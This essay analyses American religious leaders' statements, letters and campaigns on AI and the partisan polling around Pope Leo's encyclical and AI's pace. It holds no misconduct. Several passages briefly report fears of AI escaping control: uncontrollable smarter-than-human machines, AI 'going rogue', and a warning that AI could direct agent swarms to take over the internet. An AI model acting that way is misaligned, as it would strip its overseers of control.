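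Most of this was theology and general ethics. David Brenner, a lawyer and founding member of the group AI and Faith, thought the statement was weaker on "the practical issues posed by cutting edge technology".

In the last article, the signers said they didn't fear the future, because nothing people create can "supplant humanity as His image-bearers". They were writing about humanity's standing before God, so the sentence doesn't rule out an AI disaster, though a reader could easily take it as a reason not to worry. But Russell Moore, who ran the commission at the time, said no issues kept him awake at night like technology and AI.

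In June 2023, messengers at the Southern Baptist annual meeting adopted a resolution on AI, probably the first by a major denomination, according to Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies*. They called for "the utmost care and discernment" in developing and using the technology. Their most specific request was that users be honest and not deceive or exploit anyone. They wanted human dignity to be central to any regulation but didn't say what governments should regulate. The president of the denomination's Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC) then cited the resolution in a letter urging members of Congress to develop policies on AI (ERLC, 2024).

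Lifeway Christian Resources' *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (June 2026) is about church practice. Pastors, professors and representatives of every Southern Baptist entity met in April to work on it, and its listed supporters include the presidents of the ERLC and all six Southern Baptist seminaries. The statement tells ministers not to pass off a machine's work as their own, to be very careful with church members' private information, and never to let AI replace counselling. It also urges them to slow down and think before adopting a tool, but it doesn't ask any company or government to develop AI more slowly. It says God is in control of everything, "including the development of AI".

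Lifeway also surveyed Protestants, and 61% of churchgoers said they were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity. The Baptist Paper's *New ministry statement on AI released for Baptist pastors, ministers* (2026) reports that 42% of pastors were using AI or experimenting with it, while 38% were avoiding or ignoring it. Churchgoers' concern does not necessarily mean they support restraint in AI development, since someone worried about chatbot-written sermons may have no opinion on how fast companies should train new models.

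The Southern Baptist Convention met in Orlando that same week and adopted nothing on AI. Baptist Message's *Messengers adopt 2026 SBC resolutions* (2026) lists 11 resolutions, on subjects from immigration to assisted suicide. The closest, about meeting in person "in a Digital Age", rules out virtual baptism but never mentions AI, as the Southern Baptist Convention's *Proposed Resolutions* shows. The committee received 40 proposals and declined some of them, according to Southern Baptist Texan's *SBC26* (2026), so someone may have proposed a resolution on AI.

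### The letter to Trump

On May 21, 2025, the evangelical ministers Samuel Rodriguez and Johnnie Moore (not to be confused with Russell Moore) sent President Trump an open letter about AI. Rodriguez, who leads the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference, had spoken at Trump's first inauguration. Moore had served on Trump's evangelical board during his first campaign, according to Perrigo's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*.

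The letter is titled "Christianity in the Age of AI: An Appeal for Wise Leadership", though some news reports described it without giving the title. Christianity Daily's *Evangelical Leaders Urge Trump to Form Council on AI's Ethical Challenges* gives that title and names Moore and Rodriguez as signers. The passages that Perrigo quotes all appear in the full text, the Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025).

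Fox News first counted 18 signers, and the institute's page later showed 32. The most senior denominational leader among them was Doug Clay, head of the Assemblies of God. In 1983 his predecessor Thomas Zimmerman preferred to keep that church out of the debate over nuclear weapons.

The signers wanted AI to accelerate "responsibly" and wrote that the United States had to win the AI race. But they also wrote that nobody should develop "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control".

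These positions are compatible if the race is for useful tools, such as programs that help find cures. But the biggest technology companies believed they could build artificial general intelligence, which Perrigo defines as AI that can do any task better than a human expert. Trump had embraced the idea of building it before China. If winning means building the machines the ministers opposed, the United States can't both win and follow their advice, and the ministers didn't say which should take priority.

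The signers suggested that Trump convene an advisory council, or give the job to an existing body, and include people of faith and ethicists. Moore wanted the council to be nonpartisan and independent of lobbyists. The request was modest, since a president could appoint such a council and still let the companies continue as before.

### Why Trump's allies could say this

The signers presented restraint as part of Trump's success, so his supporters could agree without feeling that they had changed sides. They called Trump "the AI President", said he led the world "by Divine Providence", referred to Elon Musk as a friend and echoed Trump's slogan about making America great.

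The ministers' timing also helped. Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, was already warning that regulation would threaten America's lead, but Trump didn't call fears of AI going rogue a hoax until September 2026. Like the Latter-day Saint leaders who objected to the MX shelters in 1981, the ministers accepted the government's main goal, asked for little and spoke before most people had heard where their party stood.

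The praise could weaken the letter's appeal to other audiences. A Democrat who reads that God chose Trump to guide AI has strong reason to think the letter comes from the other side, and she may see its warning as partisan too.

The ministers who signed mentioned Pope Leo approvingly, but his encyclical a year later was very different in tone. National Catholic Register's *US Bishops Praise Leo's Encyclical on AI* (2026) quotes him as writing that humanity had to choose between building "a new Tower of Babel" and a city where God and people live together. In reactions collected by the Jesuits (2026), the Jesuit writer James Martin called the encyclical the most cogent Catholic critique of capitalism he had ever read. The ministers had described themselves as "pro-economic prosperity" and wanted one country to prevail over the others, whereas Leo condemned rival imperialisms.

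The ministers were stricter than Pope Leo about the technology itself, since he hasn't said that people must never build a machine smarter than themselves. But they were weaker on enforcement, because he wanted laws and independent oversight.

### A ban on superintelligence

Moore soon supported a much stronger request. On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names three religious signers: Moore; Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals (NAE); and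 Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI.

The signers ranged politically from Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck to Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. The Future of Life Institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures, including those of seven former members of Congress from both parties.

Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* treated Moore's signature as further evidence of strong concern on the religious right. The signature shows that a Trump ally could take this position in public, but it gives very little indication of how many religious conservatives agree with him.

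Moore called creating superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral", while Kim warned against racing to build them "without clear and morally informed parameters", which suggests that he might accept them with such parameters. The NAE took no position on the nuclear freeze in 1983, but its president has since signed a call for a ban on building such machines. That signature does not represent a vote by the member denominations.

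A day later, Moore and Kim signed a joint statement by Christian and Jewish leaders in Rome. Other signers included Gabriel Salguero of the National Latino Evangelical Coalition and Rabbi David Bashevkin, according to Christian Daily International's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*. Most of the statement is about five principles for AI: accuracy, transparency, privacy and security, human dignity and the common good. But the leaders also drew a "moral red line" against developing superintelligence until people agree that it is safe, controllable and wanted.

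Kim returned to the subject in a Wall Street Journal article the following July. In the opening passage of *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI* (Kim, 2026), he welcomed "transformational opportunities" and wrote that "we must shape AI before it shapes us".

Evangelical worry about losing control of AI extends beyond Trump's friends. Russell Moore, one of the president's best-known evangelical critics, took up the subject in Christianity Today in September 2026. The summary of Moore (2026), *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth*, includes the question of why nobody cared that AI executives thought their systems were almost beyond human control. The same month, Christian (2026), in *Experts*, reported for OSV News, a Catholic agency, that two Catholic experts on AI thought the industry's own calls for a slowdown were worth heeding.

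### Letters to Congress

Six committee chairmen of the US bishops' conference (USCCB) wrote to the leaders of Congress on June 9, 2025, almost a year before Leo's encyclical. Their *Joint Letter on Artificial Intelligence Principles and Priorities* (2025) asks for "a regulatory framework informed by ethical principles" and covers family life, work, healthcare, education, politics, war and the environment. USCCB's *Positions on Artificial Intelligence* says the conference's communications committee also supports legislation on data protection, accountability and bias.

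The 2025 letter has much less standing in the Church than *The Challenge of Peace* because it came from committee chairmen, not the whole conference. After the encyclical came out, the conference's president said its doctrine committee would lead its work on AI, The Tablet reported.

The Jesuit conference for Canada and the United States tried to make the encyclical useful to Congress. On June 2, 2026, it sent congressional leaders a letter with sections on inequality, defence, children and workers (Desciak, 2026, *Jesuits to Congress*). The letter's author, Father Chris Kellerman, planned to follow up with meetings and to involve Jesuit institutions in members' districts.

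Kellerman told America Magazine that there was no clear Democratic or Republican position on AI in Congress, and that he hoped to unite "champions of these topics on both the right and the left". He was probably right about children and workers in June. But by October, *AI Has a God Problem* (Higgins, 2026) was calling AI a polarising political issue.

Religious leaders disagreed most openly with Trump over preemption, a proposal for the federal government to override state laws on AI. On November 24, 2025, a group of 43 faith leaders asked Congress to reject it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published their appeal (ARI, 2025). Its unusual list of signers includes Kim, many rabbis, the leaders of Mormon Women for Ethical Government, and Mat Staver, who founded the conservative legal group Liberty Counsel.

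They argued that the country's founders wanted Washington to share power with the states, and that states had often led the way in making responsible policy. They also supported a strong federal framework, provided it didn't replace the states' efforts. Conservatives were already making the argument about the founders. The Washington Stand, the news outlet of the conservative Family Research Council, had carried the Tennessee attorney general's argument that preemption disregarded the role the founders gave the states. A Republican could therefore oppose Trump on preemption by appealing to a principle the party has long claimed.

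Trump signed an executive order against state AI rules the next month anyway. Defending state laws doesn't necessarily mean wanting less AI. The signers said they wanted "neither to halt progress nor unleash chaos", and a state could use its freedom to attract AI companies with lighter rules.

The most precise request came in April 2026, when 20 people from several faiths wrote to the armed services committees. In the letter, published by ARI (2026), they asked for a law requiring a person to review and approve every AI-recommended target before a strike. They would allow exceptions for emergencies and for systems such as missile defence, where delay is dangerous. Pentagon policy already called for "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the signers objected that this was vague and that the secretary of defense could change it at any time.

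Leo made a similar demand in his encyclical a month later. Axios' *Faith leaders urge Congress limit AI weapons* (2026) noted that the letter also came during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over autonomous weapons and surveillance. The letter's signers included a Catholic monsignor, several rabbis (one from Los Alamos, where the United States built the first atomic bombs) and two Buddhists, but nobody who leads a large denomination, so it gave senators little reason to fear their voters.

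In December 2026, several Catholic bishops backed an open letter against attempts in Delaware and Argentina to recognise companies run by AI agents (Christian, *Several US bishops protest legal 'personhood' for AI*, 2026). WORLD reported that more than 200 clergy, theologians and interfaith leaders had signed a statement on the subject (*Religious leaders join pushback against AI personhood*, 2026). In October, Pope Leo had warned against legal personhood for AI.

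### The religious case for AI

Many Christians think avoiding AI would be a greater mistake than using it. *Building hope in the age of AI*, an opinion piece in the evangelical magazine WORLD, argued that AI lets small churches finish some tasks in minutes instead of hours, such as translating material for missions, and leaves more time for visiting the sick. Steele Billings, the president of the Christian technology company Gloo AI, said that Christians must get involved with AI rather than just watch, according to Christian Daily International's *Abundance or dystopia?*. Billings has a product to sell, but he has a point, because people who refuse to work on a technology have less influence over what it becomes.

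The Catholic theologian Charles Camosy (2026) argued in the conservative Washington Examiner that many people at the AI labs share the Church's view of humanity. His article, *Silicon Valley has more pro-human allies than you think*, accepted that transhumanism, the ambition to use technology to overcome human limits, has a foothold in the industry. If he is right, churches might achieve more by working with the labs than by campaigning against them. Anthropic held a series of meetings with religious leaders in 2026 about how its models could draw on different wisdom traditions (Deseret News, *How should Christians think about AI*, 2026), though a company has obvious reasons to prefer such meetings to a ban.

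The best argument for developing AI quickly is that it could help cure diseases. If it does, people will die because of each year of delay, and Christians have a duty to the sick. Johnnie Moore accepts this argument and wants the United States to move "faster than any country in the world". He can also support a ban on superintelligence because he thinks medicine doesn't need it. Someone who thought only superintelligence could cure the hardest diseases would have a real disagreement with him.

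### How often does "concern" mean restraint?

Christian leaders spent much of 2025 warning about AI's effects on family, relationships, work and the church, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom* (2026). Few of those worries are direct reasons to slow AI development. The table sorts eleven of the documents by what their signers wanted to limit.

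| Document | Mainly about | What the signers wanted to limit | Restrains the technology? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evangelical Statement of Principles, 2019 | General ethics | Certain uses, such as coercive data collection | No |
| Southern Baptist resolution, 2023 | Personal use | Deception and exploitation | No |
| Letter to Trump, May 2025 | National policy | Smarter-than-human machines nobody can control | Yes, but it only requests a council |
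| Bishops' letter to Congress, June 2025 | National policy | Various harms, through regulation | Possibly |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Public policy | Development of superintelligence | Yes |
| Rome statement, October 2025 | Principles for AI | Development of superintelligence | Yes |
| Letter on state laws, November 2025 | National policy | Federal power over the states | Possibly |
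| Letter on weapons, April 2026 | National policy | Strikes without human approval | Yes |
| Jesuit letter, June 2026 | National policy | Harms to children, workers and the poor | Possibly |
| Brentwood Statement, June 2026 | Church practice | Ministers' reliance on AI | No |
| Statement on personhood, December 2026 | Law | Legal status for AI | No |

Only four of the eleven clearly ask for restraint, and only three of those concern what companies may build. A news report that "religious leaders are concerned about AI" could describe any of the eleven.

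Some religious alarm about AI may even work against efforts to restrain it. Higgins described a sermon by Joseph Hutchinson, a Baptist pastor in South Carolina with a congregation of about 150, who warned that "AI wants to be God" and connected AI to the Book of Revelation. Hutchinson gave the sermon because church members kept asking him about AI. They are clearly worried, but people who believe that AI fulfils a prophecy may see no point in asking Congress to stop it.

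All four documents that ask for restraint have links to the Future of Life Institute. The institute hosts the letter to Trump, and its representatives sent that letter to journalists. It organised the superintelligence statement, and its US faith liaison signed the letter on weapons. The Rome statement repeated the institute's conditions for superintelligence almost exactly, one day after the institute published them. The institute also supports a programme to help pastors, imams and religious educators guide their communities on AI, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (2025).

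The signers can still be sincere. Johnnie Moore signed even though he had good relations with the White House to protect. But the Catholic bishops approved their 1983 letter in a recorded vote, while these four documents carry only the signatures of leaders, some of whom signed for their organisations. A politician who dislikes the signers' cause can attack the institute without attacking the ministers.

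## Do Republicans and Democrats still hear Pope Leo alike on AI?

In August 2025, three months after Leo XIV's election, similar shares of Catholic Republicans (84%) and Catholic Democrats (89%) viewed him favourably. By June 2026, those shares had fallen to 72% and 84%, Smith (2026) reported in *Most U.S. Catholics view Pope Leo favorably* for the Pew Research Center. Over the same period, the share of Catholic Republicans with an unfavourable view rose from 6% to 22%.

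The parties' views on AI itself diverged later. In early June 2026, about two-thirds of both Republicans and Democrats thought AI was advancing too quickly. By late September they were further apart on this question, though President Trump is a more likely cause than the pope.

### Leo's ratings by party

Pew's June sample included 1,848 Catholics, of whom roughly 830 would have been Republicans or Republican-leaning independents. A 16-point rise in unfavourable views is far too large to be due to chance in a group of that size, but the 5-point fall in favourable views among Catholic Democrats might be due to chance.

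Most Catholic Republicans still like Leo, and fewer dislike him than the 35% who disliked Francis in 2024. But Francis had been pope for 11 years by then, and Leo for only 13 months when Pew did its survey. PRRI's *One Year In, Pope Leo XIV Reveals Political Divides Among U.S. Catholics* compares Leo with Francis in 2015, early in Francis's papacy. It found that 67% of Catholic Republicans and 79% of Catholic Democrats viewed Leo favourably, compared with 90% and 95% for Francis.

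Some of that difference is unrelated to party, since Leo also trails Francis by 16 points among Catholic Democrats. Leo is also less well known. In PRRI's surveys, 15% of Americans hadn't heard of him, compared with 6% for Francis in 2015. Nine in ten Catholic Republicans liked Francis in the year he published his climate encyclical, yet no study found that it narrowed the partisan gap. Leo was less popular with them when he wrote about AI.

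Pope Leo is much less popular among Republicans than among Democrats. In April 2026, the polling company YouGov measured his net favourability at +76 among Democrats, +35 among independents and −13 among Republicans. In August, a poll of likely voters in Pennsylvania found that 75% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans viewed him favourably, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope Leo XIV is popular with Pa. Democrats after feud with Trump*. The table gives his net favourability in each poll.

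| Poll | People surveyed | Democrats | Republicans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith, August 2025 | Catholics | +87 | +78 | 9 |
| YouGov, April 2026 | All adults | +76 | −13 | 89 |
| Smith, May–June 2026 | Catholics | +79 | +50 | 29 |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer, August 2026 | Likely voters in Pennsylvania | +68 | +3 | 65 |

The rows don't form a trend, because each pollster asked different people. Pennsylvania Republicans may like Leo more than Republicans elsewhere, so the move from −13 to +3 doesn't show that he recovered over the summer. The polls disagree even about Catholic Republicans, among whom YouGov had Leo at +15 in April and Pew had him at +50 about six weeks later. YouGov polled at the height of his quarrel with Trump. Its figure is also very rough, because a poll of its usual size includes perhaps 130 Catholic Republicans.

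Still, Republicans who aren't Catholic are clearly Leo's hardest audience. If Catholics are a fifth of Republicans, YouGov's figures imply a rating of about −20 among the rest. He did better with Republicans who don't consider themselves supporters of Trump's MAGA movement (+14) than with those who do (−27).

Many of these opinions are new. In June 2025, 44% of Americans viewed Leo favourably, 10% viewed him unfavourably and 46% didn't know enough to say, according to AP-NORC's *Most Catholics have a favorable opinion of Pope Leo XIV* (2025). A year later, 55% viewed him favourably and 23% unfavourably, according to The Economist/YouGov (2026). The two pollsters worded their questions differently, but people who formed an opinion of him during his first year seem to have been about as likely to dislike him as to like him.

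### The quarrel over Iran

The main cause was probably a public argument between Trump and Leo about the US-Israeli war against Iran. In April 2026 Trump threatened that a "whole civilization will die tonight" if Iran's leaders didn't open the Strait of Hormuz. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that within hours Leo called these words "truly unacceptable". Days later Trump posted that Leo was "WEAK on Crime, and terrible for Foreign Policy", and claimed Leo was pope only because Trump was president. Vice President JD Vance said Leo should "be careful" when talking about religion. Leo replied that he had "no fear of the Trump administration".

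Trump also wrote that he didn't want a pope who thought it was OK for Iran to have a nuclear weapon. This was unfair to Leo, because in 2017 the Holy See had ratified a treaty banning all nuclear weapons. But it was still a clear cue to Republicans about where their president stood.

Don Levy, who supervises the Siena Research Institute's political polls, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Leo's poor ratings among Republicans probably stem from this dispute. The timing fits, but Pew didn't survey Catholics about Leo between August and late May, so nobody can tell from its figures how much of the decline came before April. Leo had already given Republicans another reason to dislike him by calling America's treatment of migrants "extremely disrespectful".

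YouGov asked Americans whether they agreed more with Leo or with Trump and Vance about the war. Democrats chose Leo by 85% to 4%, while Republicans chose Trump and Vance by 66% to 10%. Yet more Republicans agreed than disagreed with each of three remarks Leo had made about peace, such as his hope that diplomacy would "recover its role". Few people object to diplomacy in general, so agreeing with that remark was easier for Republicans than choosing between the pope and the president.

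Catholic Republicans were less sure. Smith combined their answers to two questions, about whether Leo had been too critical of Trump's administration and whether Trump had been too critical of Leo:

- 28% thought only Leo had gone too far.
- 21% thought only Trump had.
- 11% thought both had.
- 40% said neither or didn't answer.

Cross-pressure should produce roughly this pattern, with some people siding with their party, some with the Church, and many avoiding the choice. Among Catholic Democrats, who had no such conflict, 68% thought only Trump had gone too far.

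Among Catholic Republicans, 39% said Leo had been too critical of the administration but only 22% viewed him unfavourably, so at least 17% thought he had been too critical without viewing him unfavourably. He was most popular among Catholics who went to Mass every week, 85% of whom viewed him favourably. This is somewhat encouraging for campaigners, because weekly churchgoers are the people most likely to be present if a priest mentions an encyclical.

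People's opinions of Leo only partly match their opinions of Trump. PRRI found that 67% of Catholics who liked Leo viewed Trump unfavourably, but so did 40% of those who disliked Leo.

The argument with Trump made it easier to place Leo on one side in American politics. Two weeks after the encyclical came out, the columnist Daniel McCarthy wrote in *Pope Leo Courts the Global Left* that Leo was more political than most popes and was "siding with the left". On the eve of the country's 250th birthday in July, Leo praised immigration as he accepted, by video, an award from the National Constitution Center in Philadelphia. He spent the anniversary visiting migrants in the Mediterranean. People who already saw him as an opponent of the president would have taken these acts as more evidence, whatever he intended.

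### Did the encyclical affect his ratings?

Pew conducted its survey from May 26, 2026, the day after Leo presented *Magnifica Humanitas*, to June 1. It reported no findings on AI from the survey. Most respondents had probably heard little about the encyclical, judging by how slowly news of Francis's climate encyclical spread.

The June figures therefore can't show how Catholics reacted to Leo's views on AI, but they show fairly well what Catholics thought of him when he started to press those views. By then he had lost some Republicans' support over other issues, and a Republican who discounts him on AI may be doing so because of Iran.

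In YouGov's April poll, 55% viewed Leo favourably and 24% unfavourably. In the poll that began four days after the encyclical's launch, the figures were 55% and 23%. The encyclical therefore made no immediate difference to his standing with the public as a whole, though gains in one party could have offset losses in the other.

### Party differences on AI

Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and concluded that AI was "not a polarized issue". Polls in the first half of 2026 mostly support that conclusion. The table shows the share of each party that thought AI was moving too fast. The figures for early May, before the encyclical, are from YouGov's *Trump's approval falls to Biden levels, AI concern remains high*, and those for the days just after it are from YouGov (2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026)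 reports the results of the September poll by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC.

| Dates in 2026 | Pollster | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 9–11 | YouGov | 77% | 68% | 9 points | 71% |
| May 29–June 1 | YouGov | 71% | 66% | 5 points | 65% |
| July 25–27 | YouGov | 68% | 56% | 12 points | 63% |
| September 24–28 | Labow | 76% | 54% | 22 points | 64% |

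The encyclical made no visible difference to the gap between Democrats and Republicans, as one would expect after a few days. Among people who chose an answer in the second poll, about 78% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of 8 points, compared with 9 three weeks earlier. The unadjusted figures exaggerate the narrowing because 12% of people in the second poll answered "don't know", while in the first the three other answers add up to 100%.

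The later widening is harder to dismiss. YouGov's late May sample had roughly 500 people from each party, so the gap's growth from 5 points to 12 could still be chance. AP-NORC found a larger gap of 22 points, though its different question and methods could explain some of the increase. Its figure for Democrats, 76%, is almost the same as YouGov's in early May, while its figure for Republicans is 14 points lower than YouGov's. If the change is real, it happened because Republicans became less worried about speed.

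In a poll of September 18–21, Democrats were also more likely than Republicans to call the risks of AI very serious, by 53% to 29%, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Familiarity with AI doesn't explain the difference, because the parties use it about equally. In a June and July survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 20% of Democrats and 19% of Republicans said they never used it.

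Party cues are a better explanation. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that Trump had opposed AI companies' calls for a slowdown because he thought China would gain an advantage. Republicans in the AP-NORC poll were more likely than Democrats to think competing with China was highly important. Zaller's model predicts this kind of change once a party's leader takes a clear position. This evidence doesn't prove that Trump caused the change, since nobody interviewed the same Republicans before and after he spoke, and July's figures suggest that the gap was already growing.

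Americans are still far from treating AI as one party's issue. More than half of Republicans think it is developing too fast, though their president disagrees. About eight in ten adults think it is extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, and Republicans and Democrats hardly differ on this or on protecting workers. When asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans, and 39% trusted neither. Sixty-seven percent disapproved of Trump on the issue.

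People who want slower AI development also don't necessarily trust the government to slow it. By February, Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans that the government could regulate AI effectively, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). This isn't very surprising with Trump in the White House, since a Democrat may agree with Leo that politicians should be able to slow AI down but not want to give Trump that power.

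### Leo's words without his name

Soon after Leo's encyclical came out, YouGov asked people whether they agreed with two statements adapted from it, along with others from AI executives and a critic, without saying who had made them. 83% agreed that AI feels no joy or pain and doesn't know from within what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean, and 61% agreed that people can embrace AI to relieve suffering as long as they keep their capacity for relationship and love.

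People who liked Leo and people who disliked him agreed with both ideas at similar rates. YouGov took this as a sign that his ideas about AI are less polarising than other aspects of his papacy. That seems right for these two, but neither is about restraint. The first describes what AI lacks, and the second is closer to permission to use it. A similar share, 65%, agreed with the Google chief executive Sundar Pichai that AI will open up new ways of doing things we can't yet imagine. YouGov didn't test Leo's defence of a slower pace, his demand for independent oversight or his rule against letting machines decide to kill.

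Some readers got a different impression of the poll. Scanlon, in *Poll*, a report for the Catholic agency OSV News, wrote that 61% of Americans "agreed with Pope Leo". They agreed with his words, but they didn't know that the words were his. (Scanlon also gave his net favourability as +37, while the pollster's own tables put it at +32.)

No pollster seems to have told Americans that a statement on AI came from Leo and asked their opinion of it, so there is no direct evidence of how his name affects their answers. In the poll on Iran, Republicans mostly agreed with Leo's remarks about peace but sided with Trump when they had to choose between the two men. A Republican might likewise agree that AI is moving too fast, then reconsider on learning that this is the pope's view and not the president's. Or Leo's name might make no difference, as in most of the experiments on religious endorsements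 that Sarkar and Coppock reanalysed.

A researcher could test this by showing everyone the same sentence about slowing AI down, attributing it to Leo for a random half, and comparing the answers within each party. This would take more people than an ordinary poll includes. An 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect among Republicans would require about 1,600 Republicans in each half. A 1-point effect, about the average in the earlier experiments, would require nearly 40,000 in each. A poll with 500 Republicans could reveal a serious backlash against Leo's name, but not a subtle effect.

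Existing polls suggest that Catholic Republicans would be worth testing, since 72% of them like Leo and his name could plausibly help there. In Pennsylvania, only 40% of all Republicans like him, while 54% of Republicans nationally think AI is developing too fast. If those figures are roughly comparable, that view of AI is more popular with Republicans than Leo is, and a campaign aimed at Republicans in general might do better not to mention him.

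### How Trump's circle responded

Republican leaders were divided in their response to the encyclical. Two days after the launch, Beecher Local ran the headline *Pope’s AI warnings match Americans’ responses; Cabinet reaction mixed* (2026). Vance, a Catholic, called the encyclical "profound", only weeks after he had told Leo to be careful. The praise carried little political risk because it didn't commit him to any of the encyclical's recommendations, but it still gave Republicans a cue that they could take the pope seriously on AI.

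David Sacks, the technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, warned against government power over the technology. He disagrees on substance with Leo, who wants robust laws and politicians able to slow AI down. A government with authority over the most capable AI systems could use them to watch or silence its opponents, and Leo himself fears a few people deciding what values AI should have. He wants oversight to be independent, but someone would still have to appoint the overseers. Democrats who doubt that the current government can regulate AI well might be reluctantly persuaded by Sacks's warning.

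In their best-known remarks, Vance and Sacks did not attack Leo's right to speak about AI the way Jeb Bush and Rick Santorum had attacked Francis's right to speak about climate change. Their choice was easier because the Republican Party had no settled position on AI in May and the encyclical did not name a bill they would have to oppose.

On September 28 Leo said that the experts' concerns about AI weren't "fake news", contradicting Trump, who had called fears of AI going rogue a "hoax". Leo didn't name the president, but journalists made the connection. Winfield opened her headline with "Contradicting Trump", and Lotz (2026), in *Pope Leo rejects AI "fake news" claims*, put the hoax remark in hers. Both headlines were accurate, but they meant that many people first heard about the pope's view of AI risk as the latest round of his argument with the president.

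This was when people could most easily have come to see Leo and AI in the same partisan terms. In May a Republican could praise Leo on AI without contradicting Trump, as Vance did, but after September that was harder. AP-NORC finished its poll on the day Leo spoke, so its 22-point gap can't be a reaction to what he said that day.

The encyclical does not seem to have led to any American law or executive order. Trump's order against state AI rules came five months before it, in December 2025, and the Jesuits' letter to Congress, which drew on the encyclical, was only a request. Six months is a short time for legislation, so the lack of results so far is weak evidence of whether Pope Leo will have any influence later.

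### Anthropic at the launch

Someone might understandably object to Leo's sharing the stage with Christopher Olah of Anthropic, because Leo was asking for independent oversight of AI companies and Anthropic is one of those companies. Appearing beside the pope greatly helps a business that wants people to think of it as the responsible one. Rules that slow the whole industry might also favor a leading company over rivals trying to catch up.

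Olah's presence also carried a partisan risk, because after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon that spring, a Republican could take it as a sign that Leo was backing the company against the administration.

According to Winfield, the Vatican did this to engage Silicon Valley about AI's harm to people. That makes sense, since the people who build these systems can change them faster than any legislature. But that reason supports talking to AI companies more than it supports putting only one of them on the stage. Including a second company, preferably one that had resisted regulation, would have served the same purpose and made it harder to accuse the Vatican of favouritism.

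The choice became more awkward in September. By then Anthropic was among the companies calling for a slowdown, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. When Leo denied that people were spreading such warnings for gain, he was defending Anthropic, among others, and his own launch had made it easier to suspect him of the same motive. Still, Republicans could hardly treat contact with Anthropic as disloyalty to Trump, because the day before Leo spoke, Trump said he was planning to have dinner with Amodei.
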